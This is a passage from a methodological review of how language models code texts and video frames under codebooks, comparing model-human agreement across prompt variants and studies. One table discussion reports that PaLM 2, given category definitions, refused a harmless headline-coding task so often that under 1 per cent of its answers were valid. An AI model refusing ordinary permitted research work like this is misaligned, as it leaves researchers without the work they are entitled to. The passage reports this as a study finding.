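The workers agreed with one another substantially more under the revised codebook, and because they were new to the project, familiarity with it cannot explain the gain. Their agreement with the researchers rose by only six points, which could be chance. The new wording therefore helped the workers interpret the codebook more similarly, but it is less certain that they interpreted it as the researchers intended.

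With 22 workers, a few careless people in one group could shift these figures noticeably. The study's significance test (p = 0.005 for the fall in disagreement) does not account for this because it treats the 20 texts as the sample. Alpha among the workers was still only 0.36.

The crowd result and the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues make it likely that the gain for Schub's task is real. It is still unknown how large the gain is among careful coders who have never met the codebook's author, or how often other tasks would benefit.

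### Removing parts of the prompt

A separate experiment covers all 14 tasks. Nakamura and colleagues divided the codebook template into six parts and included or omitted each one in every combination, producing 64 versions of each codebook. Seven models with freely downloadable weights then coded all 1,400 texts under every version, producing more than 600,000 codes. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each part contributed to raw agreement with the three human coders.

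| Part of the prompt | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | +3.1 |
| Alternative names for the category | +1.6 |
| Role | +1.3 |
| Definition | +0.6 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | +0.6 |
| Description of the study and data | +0.3 |

The rules helped most, although they were only about 30 words long. The description of the study and its data was several times longer and contributed almost nothing. This is more evidence that text helps when it tells coders how to decide cases, and that general background helps much less.

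Three points is a modest gain next to the 18 that people gained on Schub's task. But these rules were short, and some left borderline cases unresolved. The figure is also an average that includes tasks such as negative campaigning, where a model can get most answers right from the category's name. However, the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the rules, because the people had coded with the full codebook, so a model without the rules was judged against people who had read them.

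For six of the seven models, the 64 versions of the prompt produced more conflicting answers on difficult texts, where people disagreed, than on texts where people agreed. Mistral 7B was again the exception.

### Three codebooks by other researchers

People and models might agree in these comparisons only because the ten-word rules gave too little detail to reveal where they differ. Nakamura and colleagues therefore repeated the work with three codebooks written by other researchers, using 100 texts for each.

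The first is the scheme from the Benoit study of British manifestos, limited to the first decision, which is whether a sentence is about economic policy, social policy or neither. The second, by Stefan Müller and Sven-Oliver Proksch, classifies manifesto sentences as nostalgic or not. The third sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types, such as riot or assassination. Halterman and Keith (2025) adapted this third codebook in *Codebook LLMs* to test how well models follow written definitions.

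| Codebook | Human-human alpha | Alpha of two strong models with the original codes |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social or neither | 0.45 among the original coders, 0.51 among the three researchers | about 0.44 for both |
| Nostalgia | 0.56 among the original coders, 0.55 among the three researchers | 0.54 and 0.57 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.46 between the three researchers and the original codes | 0.64 and 0.67 |

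The models again did about as well as people, or better, so this result does not depend on the short template. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the original coders, who had no connection with the new study. For the manifesto sentences, this tendency narrowly missed statistical significance.

The first row also gives the sentence-level agreement missing from the Benoit study's estimates, which covered whole manifestos. The six original coders, who included three of the study's authors, reached an alpha of only 0.45. They had just three categories, with a list of topics for the economic and social ones and a worked example of each. Neither broad categories nor a codebook written by specialists guarantees high agreement.

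In the Pakistan task, models matched the original codes much better than the three researchers did. The codebook has 12 entries, most with clarifications, exclusions and examples, and some of the boundaries between them are arbitrary. For instance, a fight between two groups is a riot, but a crowd that attacks police is a violent political demonstration. A person coding from memory could easily forget such a rule, while a model receives the full text with every item. The study does not test this explanation, but if it is right, long codebooks may suit strong models better than they suit people, the opposite of what happened with the two small models.

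### Reporting a range for ambiguous texts

Some texts will stay ambiguous however carefully researchers revise the codebook. Researchers could apply a default rule, such as coding every unclear text as "no", but Nakamura and colleagues, like Conry-Murray and colleagues, reject this. They instead propose reporting a range that covers every defensible way of coding the ambiguous texts.

Suppose that models code 40 of 100 speeches as yes. A researcher reviews all 100 and finds 12 for which the codebook would allow either answer. The models coded seven of these as yes, which leaves 33 clear yeses. The share of yes is 33 per cent if all 12 ambiguous speeches are noes and 45 per cent if all 12 are yeses, so the researcher reports 33 to 45 per cent instead of 40 per cent. The width of the range is the share of ambiguous texts, so a vague codebook makes the result uninformative.

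Disagreement between models becomes useful again when a collection is too large to review by hand, because it gives a first guess for every speech, which the researcher can correct by reading a random sample. Suppose the models' disagreement suggests that 10 per cent of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous. The researcher reads a random 100, for which the models' disagreement also implies ten ambiguous speeches, but finds 15. The estimate for the whole collection then rises by five points to 15 per cent, and the range becomes 15 points wide.

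Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to the climate speeches, using a new, more detailed codebook. The original study had found that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were more likely than other states to present climate change as a security issue, and small island states less likely. Under the new codebook, 24 of the 200 passages that Nakamura and colleagues reviewed were still ambiguous. That was enough to leave the conclusions in doubt, because some defensible codings reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

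A simplified example shows how ambiguity in 12 per cent of passages can reverse a result. Suppose there are 100 passages from permanent members and 100 from other states, with 12 ambiguous ones in each group. If only clear yeses are counted, the permanent members lead by 14 to 10. But if all their ambiguous passages are noes and all those from the other states are yeses, the other states lead by 22 to 14.

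If the ambiguous passages were alike, no real codebook would produce that result, because coders applying it would have to interpret the same wording differently depending on the speaker. The range is therefore wider than any consistent rule would produce. It shows how much depends on the unresolved cases, but that doesn't make its two ends equally plausible answers.

A further rule would narrow the range, at some risk to validity. The original article counts a speech as treating climate change as a security matter only if it uses the language of existential threat and points to a role for the Security Council. The new codebook requires only an urgent existential threat. This settles how to code the speech about the sinking island, which the ten-word rule had left open, but the codebook then measures a broader concept than the original study did.

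## Rewriting human codebooks for language models

Researchers wrote most existing codebooks for people, and many now want to use them unchanged with models. A longer entry does not always help a model, for three commonly suspected reasons. The model may apply the usual meaning of a category's name instead of the definition. It may treat the examples as requirements and reject anything unlike them. It may also fail to apply some rules when there are many. Researchers have tested the influence of names with real codebooks, and long lists of rules mainly in writing tasks. They have hardly tested whether examples narrow a category.

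### Names that override definitions

Two projects can define the same word differently. In Halterman and Keith's example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, does not count labour strikes as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does. A model that has learned the everyday meaning of "protest" from its training text may code strikes the same way under both definitions.

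Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether a model follows its codebook. Using the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, they tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

| What the test asks of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer only with category names from the codebook | Three of the four models did well |
| Name the category for a definition copied from the codebook | The same three did well |
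| Name the category for an example copied from the codebook | The same three did well |
| Give the same answers when the categories come in another order | All four changed some answers |
| Apply an added exclusion rule about an irrelevant word | Both models tested did poorly |
| Code with names such as "LABEL_1" in place of the real ones | Both did worse than with the real names |
| Code with each name attached to another category's definition | Both did worse than with the real names |

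For the exclusion test, the researchers added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses elephants. They also added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested the model with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither. The model passes only if it rejects the category when both are present and in no other case.

The swapped names are a slightly unfair test, because a codebook that defines "riot" as a targeted killing would confuse people too. Neutral names avoid that problem but remove information that the codebook's author meant to convey. The elephant test avoids both objections, and real codebooks contain exclusions that are just as arbitrary. In a sample of answers from one model, Mistral-7B, Halterman and Keith found the same failure with a real exclusion. The model suggested a welfare category for a sentence about education funding, although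 the category's entry excludes education.

GPT-4, a much larger model and the most capable available in 2023, also relied more on a code's name than on its definition. Dunivin (2024), in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, adapted a codebook with nine codes for *New York Times* passages about the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. One code, titled "Academic Repute", covered passages in which academics engage with Du Bois's legacy. Human coders understood the title, but GPT-4 kept applying the code to Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Rewriting the definition several times did not help, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did, even with the original definition.

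Dunivin found these fixes by trial and error on a training set, and some of them improved the coding of one group of passages but worsened it for another. The entry for "Social/Political Activism", which became "Social/Political Advocacy", grew from 56 words to about 100. Its opening accepts passages that only imply advocacy, but its ending requires an explicit mention. It also covers discussion of social problems in general, which the original did not. Higher agreement with human codes after such a rewrite would not show that the model had learned the original category.

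Larger models probably depend less on names. Nakamura and colleagues tested two strong models on the Pakistan codebook, and these could hardly have matched the original codes so well if they had ignored the codebook's arbitrary boundaries.

### The same rules in a new layout

Halterman and Keith also reorganised three codebooks into a fixed format, much like the one MacQueen and colleagues published for interview teams. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that match the human labels with the share of the human labels that the model finds. The figures below are averages across categories, weighted by category size.

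| Codebook | Categories | Llama-8B, old and new layout | Mistral-7B, old and new layout | Always choosing one common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.44, 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.03 |

The new layout helped most with the protest codebook. With the old layout, both models had done no better on that codebook than a coder who gives the same answer every time. The new layout made no clear difference for the manifestos. All scores fell short of the 0.7 the researchers had hoped for.

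Halterman and Keith then removed parts of the Pakistan codebook and had Mistral-7B code the reports again. Performance was 0.29 with only the category names and 0.20 with the names and definitions. Both prompts also lacked a closing reminder about the output, and removing that reminder alone from the full codebook lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.42. The gap between 0.20 and 0.29 may therefore partly reflect the form of the model's answers rather than its ability to classify political violence, so it is not strong evidence that definitions can do harm.

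Training Mistral-7B on about 21,000 human-coded reports raised its score from 0.53 to 0.82. The model could evidently make most of the distinctions, but the written codebook was not enough to convey them. Some of the gain may also have come from the original coders' habits that the codebook doesn't mention.

### When a definition adds something

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from 2023, comparing prompts that included the definitions human coders had used with prompts that contained only the category names. The study varied three other prompt features at the same time, so each figure below is an average over several prompts.

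| Task | Model | Match with human codes, without and with definitions | Valid answers, without and with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (2 categories) | ChatGPT | 69%, 73% | 100%, 100% |
| | PaLM 2 | 83%, 81% | 100%, 100% |
| | Falcon-7B | 31%, 24% | 88%, 88% |
| Replies to rumours (4) | ChatGPT | 62%, 62% | 100%, 100% |
| | PaLM 2 | 62%, 61% | 91%, 81% |
| | Falcon-7B | 7%, 7% | 46%, 43% |
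| Framing of gun violence in headlines (9) | ChatGPT | 53%, 68% | 90%, 99% |
| | PaLM 2 | 62%, 76% | 40%, 1% |
| | Falcon-7B | 38%, 38% | 65%, 38% |

PaLM 2's apparent gain on headlines is not meaningful because the match rate counts only valid answers. With definitions in the prompt, the model gave a valid answer less than 1 per cent of the time, mostly because it refused the task. If invalid answers count as mismatches, its score fell from roughly 25 per cent to under 1 per cent. Definitions can therefore harm a model's coding before its interpretation of them matters, although ChatGPT did not have this problem.

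The results on the other two tasks are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the toxic-comment task, 83 per cent of the items were not toxic, so PaLM 2 did no better than a coder who always answers no. In the rumour task, 84 per cent of the replies belonged to one category, and all three models would have scored higher by choosing it every time. ChatGPT's 15-point gain on headlines is the clearest result in the table. Category names like "public opinion" and "politics" are ambiguous when the subject is gun violence, so there was more for a definition to clarify.

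Atreja and colleagues also had another model shorten the prompts by about half, and checked that no information was missing. With the shorter prompts, the models matched human codes 4 to 8 percentage points less often on toxicity, but 3 to 4 points more often on the sentiment of film reviews. The length of the prompt therefore affected how often these models agreed with human coders, even when the content stayed the same.

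More recent models are less sensitive to a codebook's wording but still need its content. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics. Coders use one to mark whether a chat message contains a promise. They use the other two, for a voting game and a set of coordination games, to record how many steps a player has thought ahead about what others will do. Four models coded the messages with one-line instructions and then with the full text of the codebook, without examples.

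| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73%, 74% | 47%, 81% | 50%, 81% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 61%, 64% | 53%, 70% | 53%, 69% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 71%, 66% | 50%, 83% | 44%, 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64%, 63% | 53%, 71% | 39%, 64% |

(The first figure in each cell is the match with human codes under the one-line instructions, and the second is the match under the full text.)

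The full text made little difference for promises, which are familiar from ordinary language. It helped every model in the two games, where the one-line version asked for a level of strategic thinking without explaining the levels. The gain there comes largely from defining a previously undefined technical scale, so it doesn't show that expanding an already usable definition improves it.

In a separate test, Çelebi and Penczynski made the codebooks 50 to 275 per cent longer by adding relevant explanation. GPT 5.4's results did not change significantly, either with this explanation or with the same amount of irrelevant text. However, all of these experiments left out messages on which the two human coders had disagreed. Extra rules should matter most for those messages, so the experiments may understate the effect of a good rule.

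### Examples that teach and examples that narrow

The same study shows that examples can help where written rules add little. With GPT 5.4, the codebook's full text alone raised the match on promises by one percentage point, and adding its 21 worked examples raised it by another 14. In the two games, where the written rules had already produced most of the gain, examples added less than three points. Examples and rules evidently carry some of the same information, and people may find it easier to show what counts as an empty promise than to describe it.

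These averages don't show whether a model treats examples as requirements. Suppose all the examples of persuasion in a codebook are posters with slogans. A model might recognise posters more reliably but begin to miss persuasive photographs, and the average would still rise if posters are common. A direct test would compare a model's codes with and without the examples, using only items that meet the definition but resemble none of the examples. The possibility comes up again when a multimodal model codes YouTube videos.

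### Many instructions at once

Several recent studies measure how well models follow instructions as a prompt includes more of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints and checked each constraint with a program. The strongest model satisfied every constraint less than half of the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about things such as word counts, forbidden words and opening phrases. Once there were 80 rules, none of the models ever followed them all.

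Arithmetic explains part of this collapse. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 80 in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The chance of following any one rule falls much less. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that success on individual instructions held up better than success on all of them together. But arithmetic does not explain all of the collapse. In 2025, according to Eliav, Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that the performance of the strongest of 20 models was stable at first as the number of rules grew towards 500, then declined more sharply past a certain point.

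Every rule about word counts applies to every answer, but in a codebook with 80 rules, perhaps three apply to a given image. The coder has to find those three and can ignore the rest. The figures for satisfying every rule at once are therefore a poor guide to how well a model codes one category at a time. They are more relevant when a model must answer many questions about one item, because a single wrong answer makes the whole set incorrect.

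Dunivin's study compared both arrangements with an actual codebook. GPT-4's mean kappa with the human reference codes was 0.68 when it received one code per prompt and 0.60 when it received all nine together. Campbell and colleagues' human coders also coded interviews better with half of the list at a time. Halterman and Keith, however, saw no gain from separate prompts in preliminary runs. Their categories exclude one another, so a model needs to see the neighbouring entries. If it sees only the entry for assassination, it may include a drone strike, which has its own category. Dunivin's codes can overlap, so a model loses less by seeing only one at a time.

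GPT-4 also did better when it had to justify each decision, with a mean kappa of 0.68 against 0.59 without a justification. This kind of prompting seems less useful with newer models. Çelebi and Penczynski found that letting GPT 5.4 reason before answering did not significantly improve its match with human codes when the prompt contained the full codebook. With only the one-line instructions for the voting game, reasoning lowered the match by 11.5 percentage points, perhaps because the model came up with its own definitions of the levels.

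Overload in coding seems to be mainly a problem for small models. In the voting game, the two smaller models did best with the full category rules and little or no background about the experiment, while the two larger ones gained slightly from the background. The same contrast appeared with the Cold War codebook, where two small models agreed with people less after the revision.

### Expert rulings on disputed cases

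*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* compares several ways of choosing what detail to add to a codebook, in a project that sorts what tutors say to their pupils into 29 categories, plus "none". Two education experts wrote a first codebook, then spent six months coding transcripts, discussing disagreements and revising it. The researchers had six models apply the first version to 6,595 utterances that the experts had not seen, then used the models' disagreements to revise that version in different ways.

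In the most successful method, the experts coded 120 disputed utterances and explained each decision. The researchers picked ten utterances for each of 12 categories, favouring those that drew the widest range of competing categories. The experts saw the surrounding conversation but not the models' answers or the category each utterance was picked for. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote 24 codebook entries using the experts' codes and reasons. For each version of the codebook, the researchers combined the codes of the same six models and compared them with the experts' agreed codes for 4,032 other utterances.

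| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Models' match with the experts' codes |
|---|---|---|
| First version | None | 53.4% |
| A model revised it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about ambiguities | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts coded disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
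| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours, including all their coding | 57.8% |

(The ranges reflect different choices about which entries to revise and what evidence to give the revising model.)

A model can rewrite 30 entries without an expert, but it can only guess which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose. The successful revision added the experts' decisions on those boundaries. It helped most in the categories where the models had disagreed most. In the ten most disputed, F1 rose from 0.30 with the first codebook to 0.57 with the revised one.

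The comparison between three hours and 300 unfairly favours the new method. The experts had already finished the six-month project, so their explanations drew on what they had learned from it. They also coded the disputed cases last, after practising on the other two methods. Their final codebook was also at a disadvantage, because they had settled many of the reference codes months earlier and did not revisit them when a rule changed.

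The two experts settled the reference codes through discussion. In the project's first phase, they initially disagreed on 336 of 825 utterances, a raw agreement of 59 per cent. By the ceiling that Grimmer and colleagues derived, their first answers matched the agreed codes at most about 80 per cent of the time on average. If later utterances were as hard, a match of 64.9 per cent leaves room for an improvement of about 15 percentage points, rather than 35.

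## A multimodal model coding YouTube videos about depression

Examples in a definition can teach a model what belongs in a category, but they can also lead it to reject cases that look different. Liu, Su and Seth (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Grasp Concepts in Visual Content?*, saw signs of both. They gave a multimodal model four levels of detail for each category, from no definition to a definition with examples and a reminder that other cases could count. They concluded that more detail does not necessarily bring a model's coding closer to that of humans. This is probably right for the model they tested, but their evidence for why is much weaker.

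### Still frames from 142 videos

The study was part of a project on how the look of a video about depression affects the likes and comments it receives. Liu and colleagues searched YouTube for "depression", collected details of 3,892 videos uploaded by February 2024, and drew 150 short ones at random. They first tried a model that takes whole videos, but it handled the concepts poorly and was expensive to run. So they reduced each video to keyframes, still images that a program saves whenever the picture changes substantially.

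In a workshop version with the same title, Liu, Su and Seth (2024) reported 800 keyframes before filtering. They removed blurred, black and transitional frames, as well as frames they found ambiguous. This left 725 frames from 142 videos, about five per video. As in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, leaving out ambiguous items may hide some of the benefit of a better definition.

The coder was LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a freely downloadable model that joins an image-reading component to a language model with about seven billion parameters. It coded every frame for four concepts:

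| Concept | Meaning | Human codes |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | The picture delivers information, typically with visual aids. | Yes or no |
| Interacting | The creator builds a simulated personal relationship with the audience. | Yes or no |
| Arousal | The picture produces alertness or excitement. | High or low |
| Diversity | The picture is original and varied in its scenes, colours and composition. | High or low |

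Two of the researchers independently coded 200 frames, and the third voted on the frames they coded differently. They discussed the disagreements in a meeting and made sure that agreement was above 75 per cent. The three then divided up the remaining frames and each coded a share alone, so at least 72 per cent of the final human codes each reflect only one person's judgement.

A threshold of 75 per cent is also low. If it refers to raw agreement on a question with two answers, two coders who barely met it had an alpha of at most 0.50. Liu and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each concept, and it is unclear whether they measured it before or after the meeting.

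An earlier pilot suggests that the two questions about style were hard for people too. In *Harnessing LLMs for Automated Video Content Analysis*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the same model code 203 keyframes from 25 videos, with one definition per category.

| Category | Raw agreement between two people | Model's match with the people's reconciled codes |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | 99% | 93% |
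| Presenting | 71% | 62% |
| Interacting | 61% | 57% |

Coders could answer yes, no or "not applicable". Even if they had used all three answers equally often, 61 per cent agreement would mean an alpha of only about 0.41. The pilot did not vary the definitions, so it cannot show whether more detail raises agreement. It does show that the later study included two concepts that its own research group had already had trouble agreeing on.

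### Four versions of "presenting"

For each concept, Liu and colleagues wrote four prompts, each adding something to the one before. These are the four for presenting:

| Version | Content of the prompt | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | "Does this picture communicate in a presenting style, yes or no?", with a request to explain the answer | 14 words |
| Short definition | The same question, after a sentence that defines presenting as delivering information, "typically accompanied by visual aids like slides or graphics" | 30 words |
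| Definition with examples | The same, plus three examples: a businessman presenting slides, a student giving a speech and a general rallying troops | 51 words |
| Open-minded | The same, plus a sentence that calls these "just several examples" and asks the model to "be open-minded" to others | 66 words |

Even the longest version is short for a codebook entry. The version with examples has about as many words as the short, 48-word instructions that failed to raise agreement in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The YouTube study therefore compares brief definitions with slightly longer ones, and cannot show how a full page of rules would affect agreement.

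The kind of detail also varies between concepts. For interacting, the third version lists three behaviours: addressing the audience directly, using conversational language, and acknowledging viewers' comments or questions. For arousal, it gives examples of feelings and scenes at each level, such as a peaceful landscape for low arousal. For diversity, it mostly explains the terms in the short definition, describing colour variation, for example, as the range of colours across the image.

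None of the four prompts contains an exclusion rule or a rule for mixed cases. Suppose a frame shows a woman looking into the camera above the caption "Three signs of depression". She is both delivering information and addressing her audience. A coder may answer yes to both questions, or may think that one style rules out the other. Liu and colleagues seem to have had such a boundary in mind. They explain that a hand gesture in one frame might suggest interacting but actually presents the text on the screen, because it is not directed at the audience. Including that rule in the prompts would have been useful.

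The model had to give 11,600 answers, one for each frame, concept and version. It often added explanations, so a second model extracted the codes and the researchers checked them by hand.

### Substantial gains for one concept

Liu and colleagues measured how consistently the model's codes matched the human ones. They call this alignment, not accuracy, because they regard the concepts as subjective. They show the scores in a chart without printing the numbers, but describe the pattern in words:

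| Concept | Match without a definition | Effect of adding detail |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | Very low | Substantial gains, but not with every addition |
| Interacting | Good | No substantial gain, and possibly a loss |
| Arousal | Good | No substantial gain |
| Diversity | Good | No substantial gain |

No version was best for all four concepts. For presenting, the model did much better with guidance than without it, but a longer prompt did not always work better than a shorter one.

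They attribute the difference to the model having already learned a usable meaning of arousal, diversity and interacting, but not of presenting. One frame shows a person gesturing beside the words "5th grade: Hey kid listen up". The human coders considered this presenting. Without a definition, the model answered no, and its explanation mentioned that there was no lectern or slide. With any of the three longer prompts, it answered yes. The model apparently associated the everyday meaning of "presenting" with lectures, and a one-sentence definition was enough to broaden that meaning.

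This fits Çelebi and Penczynski's results for text, where a full codebook helped with levels of strategic thinking but hardly at all with promises.

The smaller differences between versions are less certain. Liu and colleagues estimated how much the scores might vary by chance by drawing many random samples of the codes, allowing repeats, and recalculating the match each time. For a match of 70 per cent on 725 unrelated images, sampling 725 codes at a time would give a range of about three percentage points either way. But frames from one video often show the same person in the same room. In the extreme case, where the model is either right about all of a video's frames or wrong about all of them, the collection carries only as much information as 142 unrelated images, and the range widens to about 7.5 points either way. Because the researchers resampled individual codes and not whole videos,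 their chart probably makes the scores look more precise than they are.

### A caption that did not count as a slide

The most interesting case is a frame of a smiling person with a caption laid over the picture. The human coders again considered it presenting, but this time the definition made the model's answer worse:

| Version | Model's answer | Reason in its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | Yes | Captions are common in presentations, and the person seems to be smiling. |
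| Short definition | No | There is no visible slide or graphic. |
| Definition with examples | No | There is no visible slide or graphic. |
| Open-minded | Yes | Not reported |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model treated the phrase "slides or graphics" as a requirement. Under the definition, presenting only "typically" involves such aids, so a frame without them could still qualify. They repeatedly saw the same pattern for both presenting and interacting, where the model's explanations often cited the absence of something mentioned in the prompt. For instance, the model coded memes without people or conversation as not interacting, although the human coders thought memes could engage an audience in their own way.

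Another, simpler explanation for the captioned frame is that the definition doesn't specify whether a caption is a graphic. A model could treat graphics as optional and still count their absence against the frame, or it could reject the frame because it did not classify the caption as a visual aid. In either case, adding one sentence to the definition could fix the problem: "Text laid over the picture counts as a visual aid." Captions are common in short videos, so such a rule would probably settle how to code many frames, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

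The model may not have been wrong every time it disagreed with people. One frame contains a drawing of self-harm, which Liu and colleagues read as a possible call for help and therefore as potentially interacting. The model answered no because the drawing contained no conversational language or behaviour. The written definition describes creators who simulate a relationship with their audience, and a person who had only that definition might well have answered no too. The researchers had discussed disputed frames and may have shared a broader idea of interacting than they wrote down. If so, a more literal coder, whether a model or a newly hired assistant, would match them less often.

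### What the model's explanations can show

The remark about the missing slide may have had no part in producing the model's answer, because the model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text.

In the pilot, Liu, Wang and colleagues used one prompt to get a code and another to get an explanation. For one frame, the code was "No", but the explanation began with "Yes" and described a person with a microphone talking to an audience. In the later study, the researchers asked for the code and the explanation together to make such contradictions less likely. This helps, but an explanation can be consistent with a code without being its cause.

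Some of the explanations in the later study are also unlikely to identify what caused the model's decisions. When the prompt included the definition with examples, the model's explanation for coding one frame as not interacting was partly that it was a still photograph. All 725 frames are still images, so this cannot explain why the model rejected some and accepted others. The missing slide is a similarly poor explanation, since it also appeared in the model's output for the frame with the words "Hey kid listen up", where the prompt had no definition and did not mention slides. The model had evidently already learned to associate presentations with slides, so the definition may have strengthened the association but did not create it.

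Liu and colleagues also read explanations only for frames where the model's code changed between versions, and they do not report how many explanations fit each pattern. The model may have written about missing slides just as often for frames that it correctly coded as "no". Some codes may even have changed for reasons unrelated to the wording, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers do not report repeating any prompt to check for this.

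The open-minded version provides better evidence than the explanations do. It keeps the previous version's definition and examples and adds a sentence stating that other cases may count. With that addition, the model's answer for the captioned frame changed from no to yes, as it should if the model had been reading the examples too strictly. But this is only one frame, and the published results do not show that the open-minded version corrected most such errors or that it avoided making the model answer yes too often.

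More text might instead hurt because long instructions distract a model from the picture. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) tested video models on questions where the video conflicts with common sense. Very explicit or lengthy instructions raised two models' common-sense scores by 11.7 and 14.3 points, and the researchers suggest that the extra text probably distracted the models from the video. But distraction by length cannot explain the captioned frame, because the model coded it correctly with the longest prompt.

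A researcher could test the role of the examples by changing only them. One group of prompts would say "visual aids like slides or graphics", another "visual aids like captions or charts", and a third just "visual aids". If the second wording changed the codes for captioned frames from no to yes and for frames with slides from yes to no, this would show that the examples were acting as requirements. Halterman and Keith's elephant test used the same logic.

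### Chance agreement and prevalence

The alignment scores do not correct for chance, so it is hard to tell whether a definition helped or hurt. A definition can lower the match with human codes while making the model better at distinguishing the categories.

Suppose human coders label 80 of 100 frames as interacting. Without a definition, the model labels all 100 as interacting. It agrees with the human coders on 80 frames, but alpha is −0.11 because it hasn't distinguished interacting frames from the rest. With a definition, it correctly labels 58 of the 80 interacting frames and 18 of the other 20. Agreement falls to 76 per cent, but alpha rises to 0.43.

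| | No definition | With a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human yes, model yes | 80 | 58 |
| Human yes, model no | 0 | 22 |
| Human no, model yes | 20 | 2 |
| Human no, model no | 0 | 18 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Alpha | −0.11 | 0.43 |

These numbers are invented, and the actual prevalence of interacting might be quite different. Liu and colleagues do not report how many frames the human coders marked as yes, so readers cannot tell whether the "possible loss" for interacting was of this kind.

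Percentages can make agreement look stronger than it is in real data too. Ancis, Fire and Tarshish (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video*, compared how a language model and two experts coded TikTok videos by creators who campaign against antisemitism. One category was about 7 October 2023, the date of the Hamas attacks. The model and one expert agreed on whether a video belonged to it for 92 per cent of videos, with a kappa of 0.75. By the formula for kappa, they would have agreed on about 68 per cent by chance. Across six other yes-or-no questions, the kappa between the two experts averaged only 0.42.

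### Two answers for people and three for the model

The scores for arousal and diversity have another problem. People coded frames as high or low, but the prompts offered the model "low, moderate, or high". Liu and colleagues do not explain how they handled any "moderate" answers when comparing the model's codes with the human ones.

The choice could change the result substantially. Suppose the model codes 40 of 100 frames as moderate and agrees with the human coders on 54 of the other 60. If the researchers leave out the moderate frames, agreement is 90 per cent. If they count those frames as disagreements, it is 54 per cent. If they merge "moderate" with "low", it could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, depending on how people coded those 40 frames.

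This also affects the comparison between versions. For arousal, the short definition describes all three levels and calls moderate arousal a balanced state of alertness. A model given this definition may choose "moderate" more or less often than it did without one, which would change its score even if it processed the pictures in the same way. So the finding that detail did not help with arousal and diversity, and the claim that the model was especially good at both, are less secure than the findings for the two yes-or-no concepts.

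### People never coded under the four versions

The human codes stayed the same while the model received four different prompts, so any change in agreement had to come from the model's codes. This is one advantage over the test of the Cold War codebook, in which the people recoded the texts too.

But a fixed set of human codes cannot show how people would have responded to the same changes. Perhaps people who read "visual aids like slides or graphics" would also reject a smiling person with a caption. The definition would then be too narrow for any coder, and the result would be little evidence about models in particular. Or people might accept the frame because they understand "typically" as most readers do, in which case the problem would be specific to the model. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign new coders to the four versions, as Röttger and colleagues did with their three,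 and compare human-human and model-human agreement under each.

Without that comparison, the study does not show whether detail makes coders more reliable. It shows only which prompt brought one model's codes closest to those three researchers had already chosen. That may be what a researcher needs to extend existing human coding to a larger collection. It is less useful for judging the definition itself, because the prompt with the highest agreement could be the one that best fits the researchers' unwritten habits.

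### Behaviour that a still frame cannot show

Some of the added detail relied on evidence that the model did not have. Of the three behaviours listed for interacting, using conversational language and answering viewers' comments usually happen in speech, so a silent frame shows them only if the words appear on screen. A coder who followed the list closely would often answer no, even if the speaker was chatting with viewers. This could lower agreement with human coders even if the model understood the examples correctly. A definition written for full videos might have worked better if the model had received the sound or a transcript.

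The human coders also worked from keyframes, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But both sets of codes describe single frames, while the project's larger question is about whole videos. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts depend on how a video develops over time.

Newer models can take video and sound directly, but this does not always improve results. In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) gave six freely downloadable models the same codebook instructions and varied what the models received from each video. For seven features of TikTok news videos, such as conflict and calls to interact, three models did better with the video and three with text extracted from its speech and captions. Removing the sound could make a large difference for hate or sarcasm and hardly any for another task. The study shows that the same definition can work differently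 depending on whether the model receives the evidence the definition mentions, but it does not test the effect of detail because Pipal and colleagues did not vary the definitions.

### Whether larger models will have the same problem

Liu and colleagues expect the conflict between clarity and flexibility to persist "regardless of model size", because concepts like "presenting" are inherently ambiguous. They cite research in which GPT-4 still had difficulty with humour in memes and comics. They also argue that unusual or culturally specific images require an awareness of context that training on more data may not provide.

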